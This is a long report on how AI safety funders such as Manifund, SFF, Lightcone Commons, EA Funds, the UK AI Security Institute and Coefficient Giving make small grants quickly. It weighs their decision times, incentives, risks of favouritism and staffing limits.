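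Many applicants for AI safety grants have no employer and no salary. Reviewers therefore have less information about them and may need to call referees or read earlier work, which takes longer than eight minutes. A professor who receives $100,000 can add an experiment to a laboratory that will still exist when the money runs out. An independent researcher may have to live on the same amount, and will need another grant or a job when it ends. Grant duration therefore matters much more to the independent researcher. So does the speed of the decision, because a professor is paid while waiting.

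Rapid programmes in other fields fund people without an institution, sometimes through a nonprofit that receives the money for them. Asparouhova quotes acceptance rates of 26 percent for students and PhDs, 16 percent for postdocs and 9.6 percent for people outside academia in the first round of Impetus Grants, which funds research on ageing. Applicants outside academia may have sent weaker proposals, or reviewers may have found their proposals harder to judge.

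The 48-hour deadline also suited April 2020, when capable people had a backlog of obvious projects and lacked only money. By July, the founders thought slower review was worthwhile. AI safety has had dedicated funders for years, so most of the time it probably resembles July 2020 more than April. A new AI capability or an unexpected experimental result could create another backlog, and a funder might keep a very fast process ready for that, as NSF did with RAPID before the pandemic.

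The freedom that Fast Grants gave its recipients is easier to copy. They could move the money to any plausible COVID-19 research, and only had to write the founders a paragraph a month and publish their papers openly. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* describes a funded team that switched from designing complex clinical trials to AI safety after GPT-4 shortened the team's AI timelines. ACX Grants, a similar programme, almost always approves such changes.

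Fast Grants did not affect the timing of the vaccines, which its founders consider the most important part of the response to the pandemic. The vaccines came quickly partly because NIH had funded three grants at the University of Texas at Austin before 2020. That work, which built on basic research that some scientists had pursued for decades, produced the stabilised spike protein that Moderna and BioNTech used. According to its website, Fast Grants could insist on results within six months because most other funders were already supporting longer-term work. AI safety funders who adopt the same rule need to check that somebody else is still paying for longer projects.

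## How do AI safety funders make small grants in days or weeks?

Fast Grants would fund an application if one or two of its reviewers were keen enough. Several AI safety funders let one person decide alone. Nobody has to schedule a meeting or reconcile scores, so a decision can take only as long as one person needs to read a form and perhaps make a call. The funder must then limit the damage that one person's bad judgement can do. Some programmes keep grants very small, and others give each decision-maker a fixed budget. In the most elaborate version, a panel later judges the same projects, and the funder adjusts each person's budget based on the panel's judgements.

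### One reader and a short form

In its first months, BlueDot Impact's Rapid Grants programme made 77 grants totalling a little over $50,000, or about $650 each. Most went to people taking or teaching BlueDot's courses, who typically needed a few hundred dollars of computing to test an AI model, train a small one or repeat somebody else's safety experiment. BlueDot looked for work already under way, a specific cost that was holding it up, and a reason to believe the work mattered, all of which an applicant can cover in a few paragraphs.

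With grants this small, careful checking soon costs more than it saves. If an hour of staff time costs $100, an extra hour spent on an application costs the equivalent of 15 percent of a $650 grant, but only 0.1 percent of a $100,000 grant.

BlueDot then raised the ceiling to $10,000 and aimed to decide in about five working days, with a quick call for some requests above $5,000. It also began funding events and efforts to bring people into the field, because it had concluded that some of its best grants were not for computing. In some cases, BlueDot approached people already doing useful work and suggested that they apply. This is a small example of *active grantmaking*, in which a funder looks for people and projects instead of waiting for applications.

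The alignment researcher Leo Gao launched a similar programme on the same day that he asked Manifund for help with the logistics and sent it a document describing what he wanted to fund. By mid-2026 he had made ten grants of $10,000, mainly for technical safety work. Gao asked for strange and ambitious ideas that other funders might hesitate over, and told applicants to leave out the usual academic grant language. He seems to be spending his own money, in which case he needs nobody else's approval, but his savings and spare time limit how large the programme can be.

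### Regrantors

A *regrantor* is someone who receives a budget from a funder and makes grants from it on their own judgement. At Manifund, each project has a public page. A regrantor who likes a project commits part of their budget to it, often with a comment explaining why, and Manifund approves the project and handles the payment. Other regrantors do not need to agree, but they can read the comments and add money of their own.

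According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million by June 2026. They made 146 of these, worth $2 million, in the preceding 15 months. Half of the 146 were for about $6,000 or less, and four grants of $100,000 or more accounted for a quarter of the $2 million.

Many of the small grants met needs that could not have waited for a quarterly deadline. One regrantor gave $500 for emergency travel to a conference and $600 to top up someone's budget for presenting a poster in Tokyo. Other grants paid for a few months of a person's time, including $32,000 for someone to spend three months moving into AI safety research and software engineering.

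Quick decisions also helped organisations that were running out of money. Apart Research, which trains new AI safety researchers, warned that its funding would end in June 2025. Four regrantors gave it $115,000 that month, $100,000 of it from Richard Ngo. In April 2026, Joel Becker gave Lyptus Research, a new group in Sydney, two grants totalling $150,000 as bridge funding to keep it going until it could secure a larger amount. Becker wrote on Manifund that he had relied very heavily on his colleagues' opinions of the group.

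Regrantors can be quick largely because they work in the field. They may have read an applicant's research or worked with one of the applicant's colleagues, so they have done much of the investigation before the application arrives. Some also invite applications. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, asked Forethought to apply and then gave it $200,000. Four other regrantors added $165,000 in the same month.

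Manifund's regrantors also review for other funders. Three of them were the initial reviewers for a $1 million round in 2026, whose organisers wanted a more public way to fund small AI safety projects. Applicants could import an existing Manifund proposal with one click.

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which Jueyan Zhang runs, is much larger than any of these programmes, and Manifund recommends it for speed. The fund does not seem to have published how it makes decisions or how long they take, so this recommendation is the best available evidence that it is fast. Some of its money also goes through a slower competition, the Alignment Project, in which it is a partner. The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications for the project and invited 101 full proposals before choosing 60.

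### An advance on a slower round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has added a fast process to its slow one. Its main grant rounds use the slow one, called the *S-process*, in which software turns the judgments of several evaluators, called recommenders, into grants. Each recommender states how valuable an applicant's first dollars would be and how that value falls as the grant grows. The software then takes the recommenders in turn and gives the next portion of money to whatever each values most at that point (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). If a recommender thinks the first $100,000 for a group is excellent and the next $100,000 only fair, the software will move on to another group after the first $100,000.

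A full round at the Survival and Flourishing Fund takes six to eight months. Applications for the main 2026 round closed on 22 April. The fund planned to announce its recommendations in September and expected to pay the grants by the end of the year, so an applicant with a few months of runway could have closed down before the money arrived.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) can fund applicants quickly through *speculation grants*, which are advances that one person can approve. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* (2025) describes about 40 grantors, typically with budgets of $400,000 each. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn provides all the money. Applicants fill in one form to request both a speculation grant and a place in the next round. Any grantor can then contact the applicant and approve a grant, and is expected to tell the other grantors. Urgent applicants fill in the same form as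 everyone else, because the recommenders will need the full application later.

If a grantor approves $50,000 and the recommenders later decide that the group should receive $120,000 in total, SFF pays the remaining $70,000. If they decide on $30,000 or nothing, the group keeps the $50,000 and gets no more. The advance is therefore a guaranteed minimum, so the group can hire someone or sign a lease without fearing that it will have to pay the money back.

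### How later evaluations change a grantor's budget

SFF also uses the round to judge its grantors, through bookkeeping entries it calls impact futures, which don't pay the grantor personally. In SFF's example, a grantor with a $200,000 budget approves a $50,000 grant, and the recommenders for the next round then assess how good that grant was.

They measure a grant's value against the most valuable dollar Tallinn could give in the round, which counts as one. Suppose they find that Alice's $50,000 did as much good as $33,000 would have done at that best rate. Tallinn separately chooses a total for topping up grantors' budgets, and the software divides it in proportion to the value of each grantor's grants. In this example, the total is three times the combined value of all the grants, so Alice gets back three times $33,000, or $99,000, which brings her budget to $249,000.

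With a multiplier of three, Alice breaks even if the recommenders judge her grant to be worth a third as much per dollar as the best use of money in the round. If they think it worthless, her budget stays at $150,000. The multiplier depends on how much Tallinn sets aside and how well the other grantors did. If the multiplier were one, even a perfect grant would only restore the $50,000 she had spent.

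The programme has grown from $4 million to about $20 million, mainly by adding grantors. In an earlier announcement, the Survival and Flourishing Fund reported about 20 grantors sharing $10 million, an average of $500,000 each, the same as in 2025. Individual grantors' budgets may still have changed a good deal.

A commenter on the announcement pointed out a flaw in these incentives. Suppose a project has a 10 percent chance of looking far better than all the other speculation grants combined, but is harmful on average because it could cause a serious accident. If it goes well, a grantor who funded it may collect most of the top-up money. If it goes badly, the grantor loses only the grant, unless SFF can count the harm as a negative value. A grantor who wants a larger budget therefore has a reason to fund the project, especially if no other grantor would.

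The commenter was also worried about the *unilateralist's curse*: when any one of many people can act alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. If 40 grantors judge a bad project independently and each has a 2 percent chance of approving it, the chance that at least one does is 55 percent. The same arrangement helps good projects that few people appreciate. If only one grantor in 20 would support such a project, the chance that at least one of the 40 does is 87 percent. Real grantors talk to each other and do not read everything, so both figures are probably too high, but a funder that gets much of the benefit must also accept some of the risk.

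SFF's rules only partly meet the objection. Under them, the budgets are a non-binding record of how much SFF plans to listen to each grantor, and SFF may change the system if it notices problems. A bad grant can also hurt the grantor's reputation. However, the 2025 rules describe no deduction for harm beyond the loss of the original amount. That hardly matters for a few thousand dollars of computing, but it would be sensible to require a second person's approval for a project that could cause serious accidents, even if this took another week.

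### From Lightspeed Grants to Lightcone Commons

Oliver Habryka, who helped design the speculation grants, has also tried to make the main round faster. In 2023 his organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, opened Lightspeed Grants, with about five evaluators and Tallinn as the main funder. Lightcone Infrastructure's *launching lightspeed grants apply by july 6th* explained that individuals could apply without a charity behind them. The programme received about 600 requests for a total of roughly $150 million. Habryka thought at least $15 million of that was worth funding but expected to have only $5 million to $10 million to give, a shortfall that a faster process could not have fixed.

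Lightcone Commons, which opened in the summer of 2026, tries to solve both problems by bringing many funders into one quarterly round. Its *Apply for funding* lists four required parts of an application: the work, the use of the money, the people and the logistics. Applicants can keep editing after they submit. Evaluators rank projects in the order they would fund them, and funders can follow one or more evaluators or choose projects directly. When several funders want the same project, they split its cost in proportion to their budgets.

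Applications close two months before each announcement, so the wait depends heavily on when someone applies. Someone who applied on 22 August 2026 could expect an answer around 22 October, while someone who applied a day later would wait about five months, until about 22 January. If applications arrived evenly through the year, the average wait would be three and a half months, and payment could take up to another month.

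For projects that can't wait that long, a funder can give an invited person (the grantor) a budget for *direct grants*. Suppose the grantor gives a project $10,000 now. In the next quarterly round, the first $10,000 that the funders allocate to the project goes back into the grantor's budget, and the project receives the rest. If the allocation is $30,000, the project gets another $20,000. If it is $4,000, the grantor's budget gets $4,000 back and the project gets nothing more. The funder who provided the budget can make up part of the loss if the project narrowly missed out, and can enlarge the budgets of grantors whose grants turn out well.

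This resembles a speculation grant, but at SFF Tallinn pays for both the advance and the later grant, while at Lightcone Commons the later money can come from several funders. One funder can take the early risk and have the others share the cost afterwards, which removes one reason for delay. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* argues that donors to nonprofits like to go last, because if somebody else pays first, they keep more money for the things only they care about.

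Lightcone Commons planned few direct grants for its first round. In later rounds, it aims to give most successful applicants at least part of their money within one or two weeks of applying.

It is unclear whether the first round met its dates. Recommendations were due around 22 October, and by 14 November Lightcone Commons had posted a notice that the grants were decided. The notice is undated, so the decisions may have been on time or up to about three weeks late. Funders then have two months to send the money after they lock in their choices, so some grantees could still have been waiting in early December without any funder having missed a deadline.

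### Targets and measured times

| Programme | Size of grant | Decision time | Who decides | Who bears the loss from a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact, Rapid Grants | About $650 on average at first, then up to $10,000 | Target of about five working days | BlueDot's staff | BlueDot and its donors |
| Leo Gao | $10,000 | None published | Gao | Gao, if the money is his own |
| Manifund, regranting | Half for about $6,000 or less; largest recent grant $200,000 | None published | One regrantor, with Manifund's approval | The donors behind the budget; the regrantor has less left to give |
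| Survival and Flourishing Fund, speculation grants | Within a budget that is typically $400,000 | One week at the earliest; no deadline | One of about 40 grantors | Tallinn; the grantor's budget shrinks |
| Lightcone Commons, direct grants | Within the budget a funder sets | Goal of one to two weeks, for later rounds | One invited grantor, with any review the funder wants | The funder behind the budget, unless the next round repays it |

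None of the decision times in the table is a measured average. SFF's one week is the best case, and some applicants never get a speculation grant. SFF comes closest to a measurement when it says that most organisations receive their money within a month of approval, but this excludes the wait before approval. Manifund lists the month of every grant but not when the project applied. By contrast, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported that the Long-Term Future Fund's median response time was 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023. A programme that aims for five days is probably faster, but these funders could easily publish the same statistic, including the applications they rejected.

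### Favouritism, thin checks and reach

People who make quick decisions alone tend to fund people they already know. Lauren Mangla gave $50,000 of Manifund's money to Lightcone Infrastructure while working at the AI Futures Project, which was collaborating with Lightcone on new projects. She disclosed this in a public comment on Manifund. Publishing the reasons and conflicts lets donors judge for themselves, although the regrantor has usually made the decision by then. Such connections are hard to avoid entirely, since regrantors can decide quickly in large part because they know the people involved.

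Some of the people who make these grants also sit on the panels that later judge them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists nine recommenders who agreed to be named, five of whom were also on SFF's public list of speculation grantors. When SFF works out how much a grant should add to a grantor's budget, it removes that grantor's own scores. This rule stops grantors from raising their own budgets by scoring their own grants highly, but their colleagues on the panel still score those grants, and the rule as SFF describes it does not stop grantors from recommending more money for a group they have already funded.

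Fast grantmaking also risks too little scrutiny. In November 2026, Nathan Young asked on LessWrong whether AI safety had returned to the freewheeling regranting of 2022, when the FTX Future Fund gave many people their own grant budgets. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Young (2026) set aside the fraud at FTX and asked which grants had done the most harm. He wanted someone to set up a field-wide system for reporting bad behaviour, but did not know how to do this without discouraging people from speaking or acting. Austin Chen of Manifund suggested an "AI safety court" that would settle allegations on behalf of many organisations. A shared record would greatly help grantmakers in a hurry, because they could check in minutes information that takes weeks to assemble, but it would need rules to protect people against false accusations.

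Slow rounds do not necessarily involve much more checking. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who has been an SFF recommender four times, reports that the latest round had over 200 applications and that each recommender is supposed to spend 30 hours. SFF planned for 12 recommenders in the main round, who would together have less than two hours per application, spread over several months. Mowshowitz often spent much longer than 30 hours and still felt short of time. He thought the process was breaking down because there were so many applications, and that having to look at all of them several times wasted effort. Lightcone Commons lets evaluators ignore applications outside their expertise, and he plans to do so.

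A regrantor who spends an afternoon on one application may check it more thoroughly than a panel that takes half a year. The panel's main advantages are that it can compare many projects and that one enthusiastic member can't approve a grant alone. Lightcone Commons lets each funder choose whether to review direct grants personally, have staff run through a checklist, or let the grantor act without review. Staff can use a checklist to confirm that the applicant exists and that the payment is lawful, but not to judge whether the research is good.

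Making fast grants available to more people may be the hardest problem to solve. BlueDot's expanded programme was for people in its own community, though anyone can try to enter that community by taking a course. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) cannot fund an independent researcher who has no *fiscal sponsor*, a charity that receives and manages the money on the researcher's behalf. Applicants also need one of SFF's fast grants, called speculation grants, to be sure of consideration in its slow round. SFF reports that over 95 percent of the applications that recommenders evaluated in past rounds had received one. Recommenders can add applications that have not, but rarely do. Only 18 of the roughly 40 grantors had agreed to be named in early 2025, so an outsider could not find out who held most of the budgets.

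A budget alone may not bring regrantors enough suitable applicants, even when they want to support unknown researchers, as Marius Hobbhahn's case suggests. He had meant to use his Manifund budget for individuals studying *scheming*, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. He had made several small grants to individuals, but in December 2025 he gave $25,000, about half of his remaining budget, to Lightcone Infrastructure, whose work he thought was worth supporting.

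Lightcone Commons tries to widen access by accepting individuals, companies and applicants from most countries, and by dropping SFF's requirement for an early grant. By default, every direct grantor on the platform can see every application, but they may not fund people they don't know. A funder could test how well grants to strangers do by setting aside part of its fast budget for applicants none of its grantors knows, then comparing how the next round's evaluators rate those grants and the rest. SFF already collects nearly all the information this test would need.

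## Why do many decisions still take months?

The fast programmes give out only a small part of the money in AI safety, and even small grants have often been slow. The best-documented example is the Long-Term Future Fund, which gave donors' money to individuals and new projects. Its managers wrote frankly about what went wrong.

### Part-time reviewers and 17 applications a week

In 2020 the fund held three rounds, received 211 applications and made 34 grants, worth about $1.3 million. Asya Bergal became its chair in February 2021 and replaced the rounds with rolling applications, which people can submit at any time. In the year to March 2023 the fund received 878 applications, or about 17 a week, compared with four a week in 2020. It made 263 grants that year, worth about $9.1 million.

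The staff did not grow to match. Fund managers generally worked three to ten hours a week alongside another job, and EA Funds, which ran this fund and several others, had one full-time employee. Five managers each working six hours a week would have had less than two hours per application, including time to write to the applicant and check references.

The chair, Bergal, assigned each application to a manager, kept track of everyone's deadlines, and reviewed the manager's evaluation. By 2023 most applications had only one manager, so Bergal also had to give the second opinion. Managers left often, and new ones took up much more of Bergal's time per application than experienced ones. Whenever Bergal was busy, applications that were otherwise ready had to wait.

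Rolling applications made this harder. When the fund held rounds, managers could plan around a short busy period, and everyone had to finish by the same date. With rolling applications, each case has its own deadline, and there is no date by which the whole backlog must be cleared. A reviewer with two free hours will be tempted to clear several easy cases and leave the one that needs three phone calls, which then falls behind newer applications. The fund already sent its managers automatic reminders, but one manager suspected that people who had ignored one deadline found it easier to ignore the next.

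The collapse of FTX in November 2022 removed a major source of money. More people applied to the fund, each decision mattered more, and work arising from the collapse overwhelmed at least one manager.

The median response time of 29 days was still quick for a foundation, but the mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days. The two figures cover different periods, and Bergal called the mean very unstable, but the gap suggests that a few applicants waited an extremely long time. If nine in ten applicants waited 29 days, the tenth would have to wait 279 days to bring the mean up to 54.

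Bergal still thought rolling applications had increased the fund's impact a good deal, because they brought in projects that other funders never saw. The fund's defenders added that some of its most valuable grants needed very quick decisions. Applications also took such different amounts of time to judge that a common decision date would have delayed the easy ones and forced the fund to reject some of the hard ones.

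### Waiting without a date

The former head of AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people enter the field, argued that certainty matters more than speed. On this view, someone who expects a decision in 30 days and gets it in 35 is worse off than someone who expects it in 90 days and gets it in 85.

The example above shows why that can be true. Applicants to that imaginary fund would wait 54 days on average, but anyone who had heard nothing by day 30 would be among the slowest tenth, with another 249 days to wait. Real applicants do not know the distribution, so they cannot tell how much longer they will wait. A researcher who knows that a decision will take 90 days can accept three months of contract work and give other employers a date. EA Funds told applicants that it would respond within eight weeks and typically in four. Four weeks was about right for the typical applicant,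 but someone who turned down other work because of the eight-week promise could still have neither a grant nor a job in week nine.

The former head of AI Safety Support ran out of money while waiting, and had decided that the project would not continue beyond the next grant even if the application succeeded. Not wanting to apply for grants ever again was a core part of the decision to close the organisation. Several other people described similar experiences, including some who had won more than one grant and left the field to avoid applying again. They got in touch because they were unhappy, so their stories don't show how common this was. EA Funds said that applicants rarely withdrew, and guessed that slowness caused at most 5 percent of withdrawals, but that figure doesn't include people who never apply a second time.

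A funder with a three-year median timeline loses 5.6 percent of a project's value if it delays the project by three months, and all of the value if the applicant gives up. So if vague dates drive away more than about one good applicant in 18, the funder would do better to take three months longer and decide by the date it promised. It can usually avoid choosing between speed and a reliable date by giving everyone a firm latest date and answering most people well before it.

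Publishing an average does not solve the problem, because if the median is 29 days, an applicant on day 34 still doesn't know whether it is reasonable to send a reminder. EA Funds later gave more figures, covering all its funds. The mean response time was 14 days for people who had applied in the previous 30 days, and 25 days (median 20) for those who had applied in the previous 90.

Applicants could learn almost nothing from the 30-day figure, because it included applications that were still open. If EA Funds counted the wait so far on each of these, it could have answered nobody and still reported a mean of about 15 days. The 90-day figure is better evidence of an improvement, since answering nobody would have given a mean of 45 days. But it leaves out every wait longer than 90 days, which applicants had complained about most. It would be better, as one critic suggested, to look only at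 applications at least three months old, report how many were still unanswered, and give the time by which 50, 80 and 95 percent of applicants had heard.

### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

Loïc Watine, who became director of EA Funds in January 2026, acknowledged in *A brief update on EA Funds, and a recruitment announcement* that some applicants had waited too long. He concluded that each fund needed a full-time leader and began recruiting one for the Long-Term Future Fund.

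In August the fund's managers decided to step back and close it. They had made more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund at the end, explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that he and other managers had found work they considered more useful. He also wrote that many of the grants he most wanted to make took a disproportionate amount of time because they were legally awkward, going to individuals, to companies or to work close to politics. Extra reviewers would not have removed this delay. He found himself considering only grants that the host charity could easily handle.

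EA Funds replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and was hiring a second grantmaker when it opened. The fund accepts applications at any time, and most of its grants are between $10,000 and $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* describes quick and reliable answers as a top priority but gives no target, and warns that the first months will be slower. The team plans to publish measured times in quarterly reports, starting before the end of 2026. Giving no target is more honest than repeating an untested promise of eight weeks, but for now applicants again have no date to plan around.

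The old fund set aside about $2.8 million of its remaining money for existing applicants and other projects, mainly through Lightcone Commons. It also forwarded almost all the applications it had permission to share, so some people who had applied to a rolling fund ended up in a quarterly round.

### What each stage of a government review adds

Public funders usually have enough staff to read applications, but far more of them have to agree. The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project opened on 30 July 2025 and gave applicants six weeks to send an expression of interest. The institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* limited this form to 500 words for the problem, 500 for the planned results and timetable, and 200 for the budget. Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports at least 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries.

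The institute first had to check that each applicant's organisation legally existed, was financially sound and showed no sign of fraud. Its researchers then judged whether the idea was relevant, feasible and new, whether anybody could use the results, and whether the team was likely to deliver. They shortlisted 101 proposals.

Each shortlisted applicant then spent three or four weeks improving the proposal with a *research sponsor*, an expert assigned by the institute. The sponsor could narrow the question, point out flaws in the method and bring the budget into line with the work, but did not sit on the panel that judged the finished proposal. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that this was to avoid "advocacy bias", since someone who has spent a month helping with a proposal may want it to win. The panel made recommendations, and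 a selection board then made the final decisions. Each funder in the coalition could also score proposals by its own criteria.

The short first stage eliminated about seven in eight applicants on the basis of roughly 1,200 words, whereas the much longer second stage eliminated 41 of the remaining 101. The second stage was also meant to improve the winning projects, and the grants averaged about £450,000 if the 60 winners received the whole £27 million, so several weeks of expert attention may well have been worthwhile. But the institute could have approved the strongest proposals after the first stage and let their sponsors work on the details afterwards.

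The institute planned to announce its decisions between 5 and 19 November 2025, eight to ten weeks after the first deadline. The UK government announced the awards on 20 February 2026, 23 weeks after that deadline. Applicants may have heard before the public did, so the decisions probably took longer than planned but less than 23 weeks. New funders joined after the launch and raised the budget from about £15 million to £27 million, which allowed more awards but may have added to the work of finalising them.

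A wait of 23 weeks is a serious problem for a short project. The institute recommended that projects it funded directly last four to six months, so a team could have waited nearly as long for the decision as it spent on the research. Applicants asked how they could hire anyone when work had to start about two weeks after signing the agreement. The institute told them to include recruitment in the project's timetable and said it would consider later starts where necessary.

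The AI Security Institute gave no individual feedback to applicants who failed at the first stage, but it invited them to revise their proposals and try again in a later round. In February it expected to open that round in the summer. It is now unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, according to its page *The Alignment Project*. For about 700 rejected applicants, not knowing when they can next apply may matter more than how long the first review took.

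### The "fast grants" of 2024

In May 2024 the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, announced "fast grants" for systemic safety, which concerns the organisations and infrastructure that use AI, such as hospitals and banks, as well as the AI models themselves (AI Safety Institute, *Systemic AI safety fast grants*, 2024). Applications did not open until 15 October, almost five months later (UK government, *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, 2024). Britain had a general election and a change of government in between, which may explain some of the delay.

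Once the call opened, the process moved reasonably quickly. Applicants had until 26 November, and the AI Safety Institute's *Systemic Safety Grants* (2024) scheduled a first selection by mid-December, an expert panel in early January and a start date of 5 February 2025. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* reports that more than 150 outside reviewers helped to reduce over 300 applications to a shortlist of 82, from which the institute eventually chose 20. Only shortlisted applicants had to produce a detailed budget.

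The AI Security Institute had reported by the second week of March 2025 that the 20 projects were under way. The time from call to award was therefore at most 21 weeks, or 16 if the grants began on schedule.

| | Systemic safety grants | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 22 May 2024 | 30 July 2025 |
| Applications opened | 15 October 2024 | 30 July 2025 |
| First deadline | 26 November 2024 | 10 September 2025 |
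| Planned decision | Mid-January 2025 | 5 to 19 November 2025 |
| Awards public | By about 11 March 2025 | 20 February 2026 |
| First deadline to public award | At most 15 weeks | 23 weeks |
| Applications | More than 300 | More than 800 |
| Shortlisted | 82 | 101 |
| Funded | 20 | 60 |

The systemic safety programme took between eight and a half and ten months from its announcement to get money to researchers, although it was fast after the deadline for a programme that used outside reviewers and a panel. A government that wants to fund research sooner could probably save more time by preparing the next call before announcing it than by speeding up review.

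The institute set a longer timetable for its next programme, the Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025. It allowed up to 12 weeks for the first stage, typically four to six weeks for improving the proposal, and up to 12 weeks for the final decision. At the upper end of these ranges, an applicant would have waited 30 weeks for a grant of no more than £200,000.

### Coefficient Giving removes some signatures

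Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, also had a reputation for slowness. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, one of the fund's managers guessed that if most of the fund's grantees applied to Open Philanthropy instead, they would either wait many months for a reply or quickly hear that it had no time to evaluate their requests.

During 2026 Coefficient Giving shortened its investigations and changed who has to approve a grant. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigates it. Every extra approver adds waiting and reading time, and the investigator has to spend time explaining the case to somebody who knows less about it. Julian Hazell, who left Coefficient Giving's AI governance team in 2026, has written that a grant can look obviously good to a specialist but not to a chief executive with many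 other responsibilities.

The $10 million grant to Jacob Tsimerman's institute, approved in 12 days, shows how fast this process can be, but Coefficient Giving presents it as an example, not an average. Tsimerman has a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, so staff didn't need long to establish that he was a capable mathematician. They would need longer to judge someone they had never heard of.

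By the spring of 2026 Coefficient Giving had also closed its *request for proposals* on AI governance, a public call for applications on stated subjects. Luke Muehlhauser, a senior grantmaker there, explained that staff wanted more time for active grantmaking, which means working out what is missing, finding a founder and helping that person get going. Staff had identified dozens of organisations they thought somebody should start, such as one to produce a credible scorecard for AI companies and more outside auditors, but had received no good applications for many of them. Muehlhauser said active grantmaking takes far more staff time per dollar than answering proposals.

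Applicants without connections can use a public call to get a grantmaker they don't know to read their proposal. After the call closes, they have to attract a grantmaker's attention another way or go to a smaller funder. Coefficient Giving still considers some proposals that reach it in other ways. Its new Project Tailwind seeks people who want to found ambitious AI safety organisations, which helps a would-be founder more than a researcher who needs $40,000 to finish a study.

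Closing the call can also make a funder look faster than it is, because the average decision time leaves out people who can no longer apply. If Coefficient Giving takes two weeks or less to approve founders it has sought out, its average will fall, even though some people who would once have waited three months for a decision now get none.

Funders who choose their own projects may also miss ideas that none of their staff have had. This is partly why the Transformative AI Fund keeps its application form open. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* predicts that a meaningful share of the fund's best grants will go to projects its staff would not have known to ask for.

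### Are there too few grantmakers?

Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on what it can achieve. Muehlhauser wrote that a new AI grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. He argued that if the organisation hires one fewer person, that money usually sits in an account for another year.

Hazell estimated in March 2026 that only 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants full time, though he spent just 20 minutes on the estimate. Manifund's total of roughly $1.85 billion for the year would come to $31 million to $62 million per grantmaker. At Coefficient Giving, he had regularly seen plausibly good enough proposals wait too long or be rejected because nobody had time to evaluate them properly.

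Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and has sometimes evaluated applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), was not convinced. He named five established organisations, including the evaluation group METR and the training programme MATS, that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million. SFF's temporary evaluators direct millions of dollars to groups like these after a month or two of investigation. Alexander argued that if this works and is easy, Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, and that if it is too hard for temporary evaluators to do well, SFF may be doing harm and ought to stop.

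Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation can have a funding gap for several reasons. It may want other donors so that it does not depend on Coefficient Giving alone. It may have a worthwhile use for more money that falls below Coefficient Giving's standard. Coefficient Giving may have already approved a large grant, but the news has not spread. The organisation may have only recently become able to spend more, and Coefficient Giving's staff cannot reinvestigate every grantee every few months. Or it may be waiting in the queue for a renewal. He added that new staff on his team would probably spend most of their time on strategy and starting organisations, which temporary evaluators do not do.

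Alexander's argument leaves out the possibility that SFF's grants are well worth making even if they do less good per dollar than the ones Coefficient Giving is too busy to find. In that case, SFF should carry on and Coefficient Giving should keep hiring. But Muehlhauser's last two explanations for funding gaps partly support Alexander, because checking whether a known organisation can use more money and clearing a queue of renewals are the sort of work a capable outsider could do in two months.

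Hiring temporary evaluators would not cost much. Lightspeed Grants paid five evaluators $20,000 each and distributed about $10 million. Oliver Habryka said the round also took roughly eight months of his organisation's staff time, and that he would want about $500,000 a year to run it again, or 5 percent of what it gave away. The drawback of copying SFF is that its main round is slow. Temporary staff might avoid that delay by handling renewals as they arrive instead of in a round.

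Recruitment may also be part of the problem. Alexander had understood that candidates needed about six years of experience, which would explain why so few of the bright young people he knew were getting these jobs. Muehlhauser answered that several of his team's grantmakers had come straight from university or graduate school and had moved a lot of money within 18 months. Another commenter pointed out that these grantmakers had all been to Harvard or Oxford. Muehlhauser had just extended the application deadline because too few people had applied.

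Parikh partly disagrees with both sides. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* he writes that "evaluator hours" are not the largest obstacle to spending billions of dollars well. He thinks the field more urgently needs people who notice important things others have overlooked and then act on them. In his opinion, full-time grantmakers rarely develop such deep views because they spend too little time on technical work or building organisations. That was why the Long-Term Future Fund relied on people who mainly did other jobs.

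The argument about the quality of decisions is reasonable, but the same arrangement caused the fund's late answers. A fund could employ full-time staff to manage applications and meet deadlines, and pay researchers for a few hours of advice on the cases they know about.

### What a shorter check may let through

Coefficient Giving has not published a comparison of the grants it approved before and after it removed the extra steps. As a hypothetical example, suppose one grant in ten is a mistake and an additional approver would catch a fifth of those mistakes. The approver would save 2 percent of the money, or $20 million out of $1 billion. With a three-year median timeline, delaying every grant by two weeks would reduce the grants' value by 0.9 percent, so the approver would be worth having. If the extra approval took more than about a month, it would do more harm than good.

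The approver's time also matters if grantmakers are scarce. Someone who directs $30 million a year handles about $130,000 per working day, so spending a day checking a colleague's grant delays about that much in other grants. This is 1.3 percent of the value of a $10 million grant, but 65 percent of a $200,000 grant. It makes sense to let one colleague approve small grants quickly and to keep a second check for the largest, especially now that Coefficient Giving is making single commitments as large as $160 million.

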